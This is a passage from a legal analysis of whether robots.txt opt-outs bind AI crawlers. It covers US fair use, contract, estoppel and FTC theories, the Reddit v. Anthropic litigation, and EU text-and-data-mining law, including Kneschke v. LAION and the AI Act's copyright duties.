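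Chang and He conclude from *Field* that an owner who wants to avoid granting an implied licence needs a robots.txt file with exclusions. Judge Denise Cote, in New York, reached the opposite conclusion in *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013). Meltwater used crawlers to search news sites and sent its customers excerpts from articles, including some by the Associated Press. It argued that it had an implied licence because the sites had not used robots.txt to exclude its crawlers. Cote rejected this argument because the absence of a rule did not show that the news agency and Meltwater had reached any understanding about copying, and because copyright law does not require owners to take steps to stop people from copying their work.

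*Meltwater* is the better guide for AI training. Field knew about a specific practice and how to refuse it, whereas an owner who left a site open to all crawlers in 2019 was probably thinking of search engines and could not have refused GPTBot by name before August 2023. The lack of a restriction in that owner's file is therefore very weak evidence of consent to training. An owner who has since added a GPTBot rule is in a stronger position, because OpenAI cannot plausibly claim that the owner consented to GPTBot's visits. Frankfurt Kurnit describes robots.txt as potentially powerful evidence that no implied licence exists.

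But, as with RSL licences, a company needs permission only if training on the page is not fair use. It then needs permission from every owner, including those who have not opted out. An opt-out in robots.txt defeats the argument that the owner implicitly agreed, and it may help to show that the infringement was wilful, which raises the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 per work. Either way, the opt-out does not itself make the training unlawful, whereas under European Union law it can.

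American courts have not settled whether training generative AI is fair use. They weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the work. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on training language models with books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had produced too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that training without permission would often be unlawful, because large numbers of AI-generated works could reduce demand for the originals.

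In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that ROSS Intelligence, a legal research startup, had not made fair use of case summaries from its competitor Westlaw when it trained an AI system on them. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect other litigants to test the reasoning almost immediately. Ziff Davis's remaining claims against OpenAI are still undecided. Stein let several of them continue in the same December 2025 ruling, including one that OpenAI contributed to infringement by its users, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows AI copyright litigation.

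An owner might argue that ignoring robots.txt counts against fair use because the company acted in bad faith by taking pages it knew were off limits. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court doubted that bad faith has any role in the analysis. *Bartz* suggests that the source of a copy can matter, but a pirated book is very different from a page that the publisher's own server sends to anyone who requests it. An owner could also present the file as a sign that it wants to be paid for training. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count the loss of such fees as market harm, since an owner is entitled to them only if the training needs a licence.

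### What a site needs besides the file

The table shows what robots.txt could contribute to each kind of claim and what the site's owner would still have to prove. Courts have not decided Goldman's general question, mainly because they have ruled on these claims one at a time, usually in cases where the owner had done more than write a robots.txt file.

| Legal theory | Main cases | What robots.txt contributes | What the site still needs |
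|---|---|---|---|
| Circumvention under section 1201 | *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*; *Reddit v. SerpApi*; *Google v. SerpApi* | Evidence that the operator knew it was unwelcome | A technical barrier that stops automated visitors, protects copyrighted works and has their owners' authority |
| Unauthorised access under the CFAA | *Van Buren*; *hiQ v. LinkedIn*; *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Very little on public pages | A gate such as a login; access by the company itself and not only by its user; $5,000 of loss |
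| Trespass to chattels | *eBay v. Bidder's Edge*; *Intel v. Hamidi* | Notice that the crawler has no consent | Harm to the site's computers, or a real threat of it |
| Contract | *Register.com v. Verio*; *X Corp. v. Bright Data* | Possibly notice of the site's terms | Clear terms, conduct that amounts to acceptance, and a claim that copyright law does not preempt |
| Copyright infringement | *Field v. Google*; *Parker v. Yahoo*; *Associated Press v. Meltwater* | Evidence against an implied licence, and perhaps of wilfulness | Rights in the copied work, and a use that is not fair use |

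## Whether a company can be held to its own statements about its crawlers

Even if a robots.txt file has no legal force of its own, a site owner may have a claim based on what an AI company wrote about robots.txt. The owner has to show that the company acted contrary to its statements, and that the law lets the owner, not only a regulator or a paying customer, bring the claim. Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic is the closest test so far, and the parties are still arguing over whether copyright law displaces Reddit's claims.

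### An offer to stay away

Chang and He treat the site as making an offer, which the crawler's operator accepts by crawling. A company's statement "Add this rule and we will not crawl" also sounds like an offer, which the site's owner accepts by adding the rule. Besides an offer and an acceptance, a contract requires consideration, which means that each side gives something in exchange for what it gets.

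Under section 24 of the Restatement, a statement is an offer if it gives the other person good reason to think that agreeing to it will conclude a bargain. American courts usually treat advertisements as invitations to negotiate. But in *Lefkowitz v. Great Minneapolis Surplus Store* (1957), Minnesota's highest court enforced a newspaper advertisement for a fur stole at $1, first come, first served, because the terms were clear and left nothing to negotiate.

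Some of the crawler pages are about as definite as that. Anthropic tells site owners exactly what to add to robots.txt and what result to expect. OpenAI's sentence about training is much less like an offer, because in it OpenAI does not propose to do anything itself.

An owner who has read the page can show acceptance fairly easily, because the owner does what the company asked and the company learns of it when its crawler reads robots.txt. But people generally cannot accept an offer they have never heard of. Owners whose hosting platform added the lines without telling them could not show acceptance, and owners who copied a list of bots from someone else's blog probably couldn't either.

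Consideration is the weakest element of a contract claim. Samuel Williston, who wrote a leading American treatise on contracts, imagined a man telling a tramp that if he walks round the corner to a clothing shop, he may buy an overcoat on the man's credit. The man has no use for the walk, so it is only a condition of a gift. An AI company has just as little use for a Disallow line, which leaves it with fewer pages to collect. The smoke ball company in *Carlill*, by contrast, wanted people to use its product.

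The owner's best argument for a bargain is that AI companies want owners to use robots.txt instead of blocking crawlers at the network. The crawler can then still reach the site and collect whatever the owner leaves open. Anthropic comes closest to asking for this when it warns against IP blocks. But it presents the warning as help for the owner, and a court would have to read a good deal into it to find a bargain.

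Two cases about airlines' privacy policies suggest how courts might treat a company's statements about its crawler. Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA, although its website said it would not share such data. In 2004 a federal judge in Minnesota held that the policy was a general statement and not a contract, and noted that the passengers did not claim to have read it. A year later, in a similar case against JetBlue, a New York judge was more willing to treat a privacy policy as a contract, but the passengers lost because they could not show financial loss.

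### A promise that someone relied on

Promissory estoppel lets a court enforce some promises that nobody paid for. Under section 90 of the Restatement, the claimant needs:

1. a promise;
2. reliance that the speaker should reasonably have expected, which can consist of doing something or of holding back from doing it;
3. actual reliance of that kind;
4. circumstances in which "injustice can be avoided only by enforcement of the promise".

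Courts in California, where several of the large AI companies have their headquarters, also require the promise to be clear and unambiguous.

Promissory estoppel suits site owners better than contract does because they don't have to give the company anything in return. OpenAI's advice that crawling "will stop" after a Disallow line, or Anthropic's "we will honor" for the shared training signal, could count as a clear promise. The companies can also foresee that site owners will rely on these statements, since the pages consist largely of instructions.

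It is less certain that a page addressed to everyone is specific enough. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo executive promised her by telephone to have them removed, but Yahoo left them up. The Ninth Circuit allowed her to pursue a claim based on that promise, but added that a general policy of monitoring profiles would not have been enough. A crawler page falls between the two because it is as public as a policy but gives each reader exact instructions for getting a particular result.

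The weakest part of an owner's claim is usually reliance. Adding two lines to a text file involves no sacrifice, so the owner must have given up something else by relying on the company's statement.

### A worked example of reliance

Ziff Davis's complaint against OpenAI describes the kind of conduct that could support a reliance claim. In Stein's summary, Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI "publicly promoted and privately encouraged" the use of robots.txt before it reconfigured GPTBot to bypass the files. Stein rejected the complaint because robots.txt is not an access control, so he did not need to decide whether these allegations were true. Ziff Davis also did not use them to claim reliance.

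Suppose a smaller publisher could prove the same sequence of events against an AI company. The figures are invented. The publisher reads the company's crawler page, adds the rule and turns down a bot-blocking service that costs $300 a month. The crawler stays away for a year. Then the company reconfigures the crawler, which downloads 400,000 pages of about one megabyte each over the next six months before the publisher notices.

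The publisher would need a dated copy of the page containing the company's statement and evidence that someone on its staff had read it. It would also need server logs showing requests from the company's own addresses, because any scraper can call itself GPTBot, and it would have to exclude requests for robots.txt. Above all, it would need something like an email to the blocking service saying, "We don't need this, because the company says its crawler obeys robots.txt," and proof that the block would have worked. A publisher that never considered a block gave up nothing, and one that bought a block anyway did not rely on the company. Once the logs show the crawler ignoring the rule, further reliance is no longer reasonable, so the publisher could not claim for the period after that.

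Private encouragement of the sort Ziff Davis alleged would greatly help a publisher's claim, because an email from the company to that publisher would be much closer to the telephone call in *Barnes* than a help page is.

The publisher's loss is harder to establish than its reliance. If it pays 8 cents per gigabyte of traffic, the 400 gigabytes cost it $32.

A court that compensated only for reliance would ask where the publisher would be if the company had never said anything. The publisher would have paid $5,400 for the blocking service over the 18 months. Trusting the company saved it that money, which is far more than it lost on traffic, so it has no loss on this measure unless the copied pages themselves had a price.

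A more generous court would try to put the publisher in the position it would have been in if the company had kept its word. The publisher would have had neither the traffic nor the bill for the service, so it could claim the $32 plus the value of the copies. But Section 90 allows a court to limit the remedy "as justice requires", so the publisher cannot count on the larger award.

A claim for damages therefore depends almost entirely on what the copies were worth. Some publishers can point to a market. Google agreed in February 2024 to pay Reddit $60 million a year to license its users' content, according to Courthouse News' *Reddit sues AI startup claiming chatbot trained on stolen data* (2025). But such a fee can cover more than copied pages. Reddit's licensees, for example, also receive automatic notices when users delete posts. The publisher would also have to show that the company would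 have paid for a licence rather than gone without, and American courts award lost profits only if the claimant proves them with reasonable certainty. A publisher that has never had a licensing offer would struggle to do that, and might do better to ask for an order that the company obey the rule from now on.

### Deception and the Federal Trade Commission

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, and only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can enforce it. Under the agency's policy statement of 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

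- A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
- The consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The statement, omission or practice is material, which means that it is likely to affect what they do or choose about a product.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that any particular person relied on the statement and lost money. A crawler page that says "always respect" would be a strong candidate for a deception case if the crawler regularly fetched pages that robots.txt disallows. It is reasonable for a site owner to take "respect" to mean "obey", and an owner who knew the truth might well have installed a block. The FTC would have a harder case against a company that lists its exceptions on the same page, as Amazon does.

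It is unclear whether website owners count as "consumers" under the test. The FTC has long treated small businesses as consumers, and in *FTC v. IFC Credit* (2008) a federal court in Illinois agreed with it in a case about equipment leases sold to small firms and churches. A blogger or a local shop with a website could therefore qualify, though a large newspaper group seems less likely to. But those firms and churches had agreed to pay for something, while a site owner buys nothing from an AI company by allowing or blocking its crawler. The FTC would therefore also have to argue that the owner's choice concerns a product.

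The FTC's 2012 case against Google is the nearest precedent, because it too concerned a help page about an opt-out. Google's advertising network used cookies, small files stored by the browser, to follow people across websites and choose advertisements for them. Google offered an opt-out, but on its help page it told users of Apple's Safari browser that they did not need it, because Safari blocked such cookies by default and leaving that setting alone "effectively accomplishes the same thing".

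Safari made an exception to the block when a person submitted a form to a site. According to the FTC, Google used code that made the browser behave as if the person had submitted a form. Safari then accepted a temporary cookie from Google's advertising domain, and after that it accepted others from the same domain, including the tracking cookie the setting should have stopped. Google denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $22.5 million, then the largest penalty the FTC had obtained for a violation of one of its orders.

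The case closely resembles robots.txt, because in both a company tells people that a setting outside its own products will keep it away, which gives them little reason to take further precautions. Like publishers, the people Google misled had not necessarily bought or signed up for anything from the company, since its advertising network reached them on other companies' sites. But they were individuals whose browsing Google was recording, which is a much more familiar subject for consumer protection than the copying of a publisher's articles.

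Google paid a penalty only because it was already under an order. In 2011 it had settled FTC charges over Buzz, a social network launched inside Gmail. The settlement barred Google from misrepresenting how much control people had over the collection of their information, and each violation carried a penalty of up to $16,000. The FTC argued that the Safari help page broke that order. Ordinarily the agency cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order against repeating the conduct and seek fines if the company breaks the order. In *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also removed the agency's usual way of getting money back for the people affected.

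An AI company with no earlier order would therefore probably not be fined the first time. Even Google's order would not obviously help a publisher, because it concerns information from or about individuals, and most news articles and recipes are not that kind of information.

The FTC can also seek the deletion of a company's models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app that had misled users about facial recognition and kept photographs after promising to delete them. Everalbum had to delete the photographs and the facial recognition models it had developed with them. If the FTC applied the same remedy to a language model trained on pages that a company had said it would leave alone, the company could lose far more than $22.5 million. But a single site's pages are a tiny part of such a model's training data, and the FTC would have to persuade a court or the company that deleting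 the model was proportionate.

### Who can sue for false advertising

Businesses can sue each other over false advertising under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. The claimant must show that the defendant's commercial advertising or promotion included a false or misleading statement of fact about goods, services or commercial activities. The statement must be material and likely to deceive the people it reaches, and it must have harmed the claimant.

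In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court limited false advertising claims under the Lanham Act to plaintiffs whose sales or reputation were harmed, normally because the false statement led customers to take their business elsewhere. The Court said that neither a consumer who buys a bad product because of a false advertisement nor a business misled by its supplier can sue under the act.

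Standing is the weakest element of a site owner's false advertising claim over a misleading crawler page. The owner believed the company and was harmed, but did not lose customers because of what the page said. It is also doubtful that a technical help page counts as advertising. A publisher might argue that readers chose a chatbot over its site because the AI company advertised that it respected websites, but it would need evidence that readers care about robots.txt. A rival AI company that pays for its data might have a better claim if it could show that business customers chose a cheaper competitor because they believed the competitor's data was just as properly obtained.

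California's Unfair Competition Law is broader. It covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a practice can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even without the intent that ordinary fraud requires. Since a 2004 ballot measure, however, private claimants must have lost money or property as a result of the practice. For misleading statements, the California Supreme Court's decision in *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009) also requires the person bringing the claim to have relied on the statement. The publisher that turned down the blocking service could try to meet this test. Even then it could not get damages, only an injunction and the return of money or property it had given the company. It may have given the company nothing, so the injunction would be the more useful remedy.

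Customers have an easier time than site owners holding an AI company to its statements. In a proposed class action, subscribers accuse Anthropic of misleading them about how much use they would get from the top-tier versions of its chatbot, Claude. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a federal magistrate judge in California narrowed the case but let it continue because the advertising was "plausibly misleading". Unlike site owners, who pay AI companies nothing, these subscribers paid for what the advertising described.

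### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco Superior Court on 4 June 2025, asking for a jury trial, damages and an order barring Anthropic from using Reddit's content. It brought five claims under California law and no copyright claim. The five were breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels, interference with Reddit's contracts with its users, and unfair competition.

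Reddit quotes several of Anthropic's public statements against it. Anthropic has said that it honors industry standard directives such as robots.txt and that it does not intend to train its models on personal data. Its most specific statement came in July 2024, after Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, accused it of exploiting Reddit's content. An Anthropic spokesperson told The Verge that Reddit had been "on our block list for web crawling since mid-May" and that the company had added no Reddit addresses to its crawler since then.

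Reddit alleges that this was false. According to Courthouse News, Reddit said in its complaint that its logs showed Anthropic's bots "accessed or attempted to access" the platform more than 100,000 times in the following months. In its *Motion to Remand* (2025), Reddit dropped "attempted" and said the bots accessed its content more than 100,000 times. The difference could matter at trial because attempts could include requests that Reddit's servers refused. The total could also include requests for the robots.txt file, which even a crawler that obeys the rules has to make.

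The parties may also disagree about what the spokesperson's statement covered. Reddit describes it as an assurance that ClaudeBot "and other Anthropic agents" no longer accessed the site, but the spokesperson spoke of a block list for web crawling. If some visits came from a program that fetched pages for users, Anthropic could argue that the statement did not cover them. The logs should settle much of this if they identify the programs and the pages, but no court has examined them yet.

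Reddit alleges that Anthropic trained on Reddit in earlier years, relying partly on a paper that Anthropic researchers published in December 2021. They reported that training on large collections of human preferences, including data from Reddit comments, made later fine-tuning more efficient, and they listed the subreddits with the best data. The paper is good evidence that Anthropic used Reddit data in research, but it is not evidence about visits after May 2024. Reddit also cites Claude's answers about its own training data. Those deserve little weight, because a chatbot can answer confidently about its training without having any record of it.

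Anthropic told reporters that it disagreed with Reddit's claims and would defend itself "vigorously", according to Fortune (2025). It began by moving the case to federal court on 3 July 2025, arguing that Reddit was really complaining about copying, which the federal Copyright Act governs. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* quotes the company as writing, "These mere labels do not and cannot change the gravamen of Reddit's suit." Mediation on 1 August failed, and Reddit asked the federal court to send the case back.

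The choice of court mattered to both sides because Anthropic could answer a copyright claim by arguing that training is fair use, a defence that does not apply to a breach of contract claim. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that Reddit wanted to avoid a pure copyright fight "because those claims are harder to prove".

Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back on 30 March 2026. She accepted that Reddit's content is the kind of work copyright covers, but concluded that each claim involved something more than copying, such as limits on how bots may access the site, strain on its servers or "affirmative misrepresentations made by Anthropic". Loeb & Loeb explain that the extra element in the "fraudulent" part of the unfair competition claim was Reddit's allegation that Anthropic claimed to honor robots.txt while ignoring it.

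Thompson wrote in the order that the court "finds" the two companies "contractually bound by Reddit's User Agreement". Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, points out that this and similar statements rest on the allegations in Reddit's complaint, and that the order decides only where the case belongs. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer had likewise called Reddit's theory "an allegation of a bargain". He did agree with Thompson that the user agreement lets bots onto the site but does not allow scraping, which leaves open whether Anthropic ever accepted the agreement.

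The argument over copyright continued after Thompson's order. To keep the case in federal court, Anthropic had to overcome a strong presumption against moving cases there, and the judge had to resolve any doubt in Reddit's favour. Back in state court, Anthropic raised preemption again as an ordinary defence in a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss. Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on 12 August 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Miller (2026), in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, reports that Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's argument about its users' privacy but gave no indication of how he would rule. On 26 September, Rijo wrote that Anthropic had not yet had to answer the allegations on the merits.

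Reddit's privacy argument depends on an arrangement that few other sites have. Reddit promises users control over their posts and requires its licensees to connect to a system that notifies them when a user deletes something, so that they can delete it too. Reddit says that Anthropic refused such a licence and so kept Reddit from honouring its promises.

Most of Reddit's case does not depend on Anthropic's statements. The contract claim rests on Reddit's user agreement, which prohibits scraping and commercial use without written consent, and Reddit has to show that Anthropic accepted those terms. Frankfurt Kurnit thinks it helps that Reddit offers an authorised route to its data, because a company that bypasses it looks more like a knowing violator. The trespass claim concerns Reddit's servers. Only the unfair competition claim uses Anthropic's statements directly, and Reddit will have to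 connect its losses to them.

Reddit says that it lost licensing revenue and server capacity, and that it pays its content delivery networks, the services that carry its pages to visitors, by the amount of traffic. These are real kinds of loss, but the alleged scraping would have caused them whether or not Anthropic had said anything to The Verge. Reddit's chief executive had accused Anthropic before the spokesperson spoke, so it may be hard to argue that Reddit then relied on the denial. Reddit's argument would be stronger if it could show that it held off blocking or suing Anthropic because of the statement. A small site that believed Anthropic's help page might have a better reliance argument, although it would have far less money at stake and a much smaller legal budget.

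### Firm and aspirational commitments in European consumer law

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 has a rule that deals directly with the difference between a commitment and a hope. Under Article 6(2)(b), a business misleads consumers if it breaks a commitment in a code of conduct that it has undertaken to follow, provided that:

- the commitment is "not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified";
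- the business has indicated in its commercial practice that the code binds it;
- the breach is likely to make an average consumer take a decision about a transaction that they would not otherwise have taken.

Google's statement that its common crawlers "always respect" robots.txt is firm, and anyone with server logs can check it. Its statement that it "aim[s] to support" the shared training signal only expresses a goal. Anthropic's "we will honor" is a firm commitment, but a site owner cannot verify whether the company trained on a page. The commitment might still count as verifiable if an auditor or regulator with access to the training data could check it.

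The rule covers commitments in a code of conduct, which the directive defines as an agreement or set of rules on the behaviour of businesses that undertake to be bound by it. A company's own help page is probably not a code in this sense. Amazon's statement that its crawlers respect the Robots Exclusion Protocol is closer to one because it refers to rules that others also follow, but the protocol has no signatories and is worded only as a request. A false statement on a help page could instead fall under the directive's general ban on misleading consumers, in Article 6(1).

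A more basic limit for most site owners is that the directive protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. That excludes newspapers and online shops. A hobby blogger qualifies as a consumer, but adding a line to robots.txt is hardly a decision about buying or using a product. The directive is a much better fit for subscribers who choose a chatbot because its maker promises to respect websites.

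Member states may give businesses more protection, and Germany does. Its Act against Unfair Competition also prohibits misleading "other market participants", which can include publishers. The Act lists false statements about complying with a binding code of conduct as potentially misleading. But the right to seek an injunction belongs mainly to competitors and qualified associations, so a German publisher that does not compete with the AI company would usually have to persuade its trade association to sue.

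## How European law turns an opt-out into a duty

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a law about opt-outs. Its 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market lets companies copy works for automated analysis unless the rightholders have objected in the required form. Since 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of large models to look for those objections. Most of the big developers have signed a voluntary code that lists robots.txt as one place to look.

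### How a reservation makes copying unlawful

*Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns and trends. Mining normally involves copying, which copyright law reserves to the rightholder. Article 4 resolves the conflict as follows:

1. Copying a protected page is a reproduction, and only the rightholder may authorise it.
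2. Article 4(1) removes the need for permission if someone copies "lawfully accessible" works in order to mine them. It applies to everyone, including businesses.
3. Article 4(3), which IPPT's *Article 4* reproduces, withdraws this exception if the rightholder has "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content published online. This statement is called a rights reservation.
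4. Without the exception, the copy infringes copyright unless the company has a licence or can rely on another exception.

The duty therefore comes from copyright, which already prohibited the copying, and the reservation only removes the exception that would have allowed it. A Disallow line can decide whether the copying was lawful in the EU, but it does not remove a fair use defence in the United States.

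All this assumes that training a generative model is a form of mining. The Directive is three years older than ChatGPT, and some rightholders argue that lawmakers never intended the exception to cover such models. If they are right, companies need permission for every protected work, and rightholders don't need to opt out. But the AI Act links reservations to model training, and according to Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), EU courts have consistently treated AI training as mining. However, in November 2025 a Munich court held that the exception did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised and could reproduce.

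### Why researchers can ignore an opt-out

Article 3 contains a separate exception that lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities and libraries, mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Rightholders cannot opt out of this exception, and Article 7 makes contract terms that contradict it unenforceable.

Lawmakers wanted to free researchers from negotiating with each publisher, and an opt-out from the research exception would have let publishers block them again. They also expected research mining to do little harm. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* cites recital 17, under which member states need not compensate rightholders for such mining. Article 4 lets a publisher's commercial rivals mine its works, so the potential harm is greater and rightholders can opt out.

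The Directive sets conditions to stop companies from using a research organisation as a front. The organisation must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research or have a public interest mission. A company with decisive influence over it must not get preferential access to the results. These conditions don't prevent a research organisation from publishing a dataset that companies then use, as happened in the leading German case.

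### Kneschke v. LAION

LAION, a German non-profit association, built a dataset of nearly six billion links to images on the web, each with a description. It downloaded the images to check that they matched their descriptions. One was by the photographer Robert Kneschke, and LAION took it from the website of a picture agency whose terms prohibited automated downloading. Kneschke sued in Hamburg.

The Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024 because LAION could rely on the research exception. According to *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025), the court reasoned that creating a dataset to give it away free is a non-commercial purpose, whatever use third parties make of it later. The agency's terms could not change that result.

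The judges nevertheless discussed whether LAION could have relied on the general exception, and doubted it. According to *Landmark Court Decision in the EU*, they thought the agency could reserve the rights and Kneschke could invoke that reservation. They also thought that a sentence written for people could be "machine-readable", because modern AI can work out what it means. They reasoned that it would be odd to let companies build ever better language models under the exception without expecting them to use such models to read an opt-out.

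On 10 December 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal but disagreed with the lower court about the general exception. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* explains that the court held LAION could use both exceptions, because a reservation in natural language was not machine-readable at the time. The court relied on the German legislature's reason for requiring machine-readable reservations, which was to let mining run automatically. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), Kneschke had not shown that software could process the agency's terms in the second half of 2021, when LAION made the copy. heise online's *AI Training* adds that the rightholder has to provide the reservation in machine-readable form and the user has to prove that it complied.

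The appeal court asked what software could do in 2021, so its answer may not hold for copies made now. Language models in 2026 can easily read a paragraph of website terms, but doing so reliably and cheaply for billions of pages is harder. Kneschke has appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. The case summary *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* listed the appeal as pending in July 2026.

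The research exception that protected LAION does not automatically cover companies that use its dataset. The dataset contains links, so a company that wants to train on the images has to download them itself. If it does so for commercial purposes, it needs the general exception, which is subject to any reservation by the rightsholder.

### A file that names only some crawlers

*DPG Media v. HowardsHome*, decided by the Amsterdam District Court in October 2024, concerned robots.txt more directly. DPG Media and other Dutch news publishers sued HowardsHome, a media monitoring company that scraped their sites to tell clients about the news. The publishers said they had opted out. HowardsHome replied that the publishers' robots.txt files excluded only certain AI crawlers by name, including GPTBot, and the court did not accept those exclusions as a valid opt-out against HowardsHome.

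Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* summarises the judgment's wider principle: Article 4(3) does not require any particular technical standard, but automated systems must be able to detect and process the reservation in practice. In October 2025 the Danish Maritime and Commercial Court was more generous to rights holders, holding that a scraping ban on a publicly accessible web page setting out a site's data policy could be an appropriate reservation. Neither case was about AI training.

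The Amsterdam result is hard on publishers, who cannot name a crawler they have never heard of. They could use the wildcard group, but that would also block any search engine they forgot to exempt. Still, the Directive requires an express reservation, and a line that names GPTBot does not expressly reserve rights against a Dutch media monitor. A publisher might well object to one company and accept another.

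### Like Company v. Google

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, may clarify some of this. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news portals, sued Google over the use of its articles in the Gemini chatbot. In April 2025 a Budapest court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two of them about training. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the Request for Preliminary Ruling* urged caution because the facts were "murky".

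Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court on the case, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026) reports that he advised the judges not to answer the training questions, for two reasons. There was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. The case also rests on press publishers' special right over the "online use" of their publications, which in his view does not cover training. He added, for completeness, that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works.

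*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the two conditions that Szpunar attached: developers must not take works from obvious pirate sources or get round technical protection, and they must respect opt-outs. Szpunar names robots.txt as a common way to opt out and expressly includes Google-Extended. Even website terms might be enough, if current crawlers can understand them reliably. This comes close to reconciling the Hamburg courts, since whether a plain-language opt-out is valid would depend on the technology in use.

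His acceptance of Google-Extended matters because that token does not control fetching. If it counts, a rightholder can let a company crawl a page and still reserve the right to mine it. The shared training signal should then count too, since it is machine-readable and explicitly refers to training.

The opinion gives publishers limited assurance for now, because it does not bind the judges. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) also states that its answers to the hypothetical questions are sometimes "a provisional view only". If the Court follows the Advocate General's advice, it will not address training or opt-outs. Digital Policy Alert lists the case as under deliberation.

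The Court is more likely to rule on grounding. Szpunar proposes that a chatbot can infringe the press publishers' right if it accessed the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall, or if its answer copies the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Facts remain free for anyone to use. Robots.txt would probably not count as a barrier like a paywall, because crawlers can ignore it.

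Google argued that publishers who leave articles open implicitly license chatbots to reuse them. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Szpunar rejected this argument but also doubted that Like Company's only example was an infringement. In that example, Gemini was asked to summarise an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and it made up the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned.

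### What the AI Act adds

A publisher that wants to enforce a reservation under the Directive has to find out who copied its pages and then sue. The publisher Like Company could not show that Google had trained on its articles, and few publishers could do so more easily. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, shifts some of this work to developers.

Article 53(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. These providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, must "identify and comply with" reservations under Article 4(3), including through state-of-the-art technologies. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, even to providers that release their models openly. Providers of models that were already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

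The word "identify" means a developer cannot wait for rightholders to complain. The Hamburg Regional Court also used this provision to support its view of plain-language terms, since a state-of-the-art crawler could presumably read them.

The Act may also reach further geographically than the Directive. Copyright is territorial, so a German court can do little under German copyright law about copies made on a server in Iowa. Recital 106 of the Act says that providers who offer a model in the EU should comply with the copyright duty wherever they trained it. Otherwise, a company could avoid European opt-outs by training abroad. But recitals only help to interpret a law, and lawyers disagree about whether this one can, in effect, extend EU copyright rules to training outside the EU.

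Article 53 requires a company to have a policy, but not to guarantee that no reserved page ever enters a training set. Under recital 108, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, should not check the training data work by work, so one missed robots.txt file would hardly prove a breach. But a company whose crawlers routinely ignored such files would find it hard to argue that it had a policy in place, even if it had written one down.

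Providers must also publish a summary of their training data. Szpunar refers to this summary when addressing how rightholders can check whether a company respected their opt-out. It will not help most sites much, because the Commission's template asks large providers to list only the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. A small publisher's domain may not be on the list.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties through the AI Office. It can:

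- demand documents and information;
- evaluate a model;
- order a provider to comply, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Publishers do not receive the money from fines, and the Act gives them no claim for damages. They can send the AI Office evidence, such as server logs, but the office decides whether to act.

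### The Code of Practice and its robots.txt measure

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. Under Measure 1.3 of its copyright chapter, which covers rights reservations, signatories "commit" to "employ web-crawlers that read and follow instructions" in robots.txt, as defined in the 2022 standard.

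"Follow" is a stronger verb than most of the companies use on their own crawler pages. By signing the Code, OpenAI committed to using crawlers that follow the instructions in robots.txt, which its own page only hints at. The measure also covers crawlers that others run on a signatory's behalf.

The reference to the standard could cause problems for Amazon, another signatory. Amazon treats an unreachable robots.txt file as missing, even when the server is at fault, and that practice is hard to reconcile with the Code for any Amazon crawler that collects training data.

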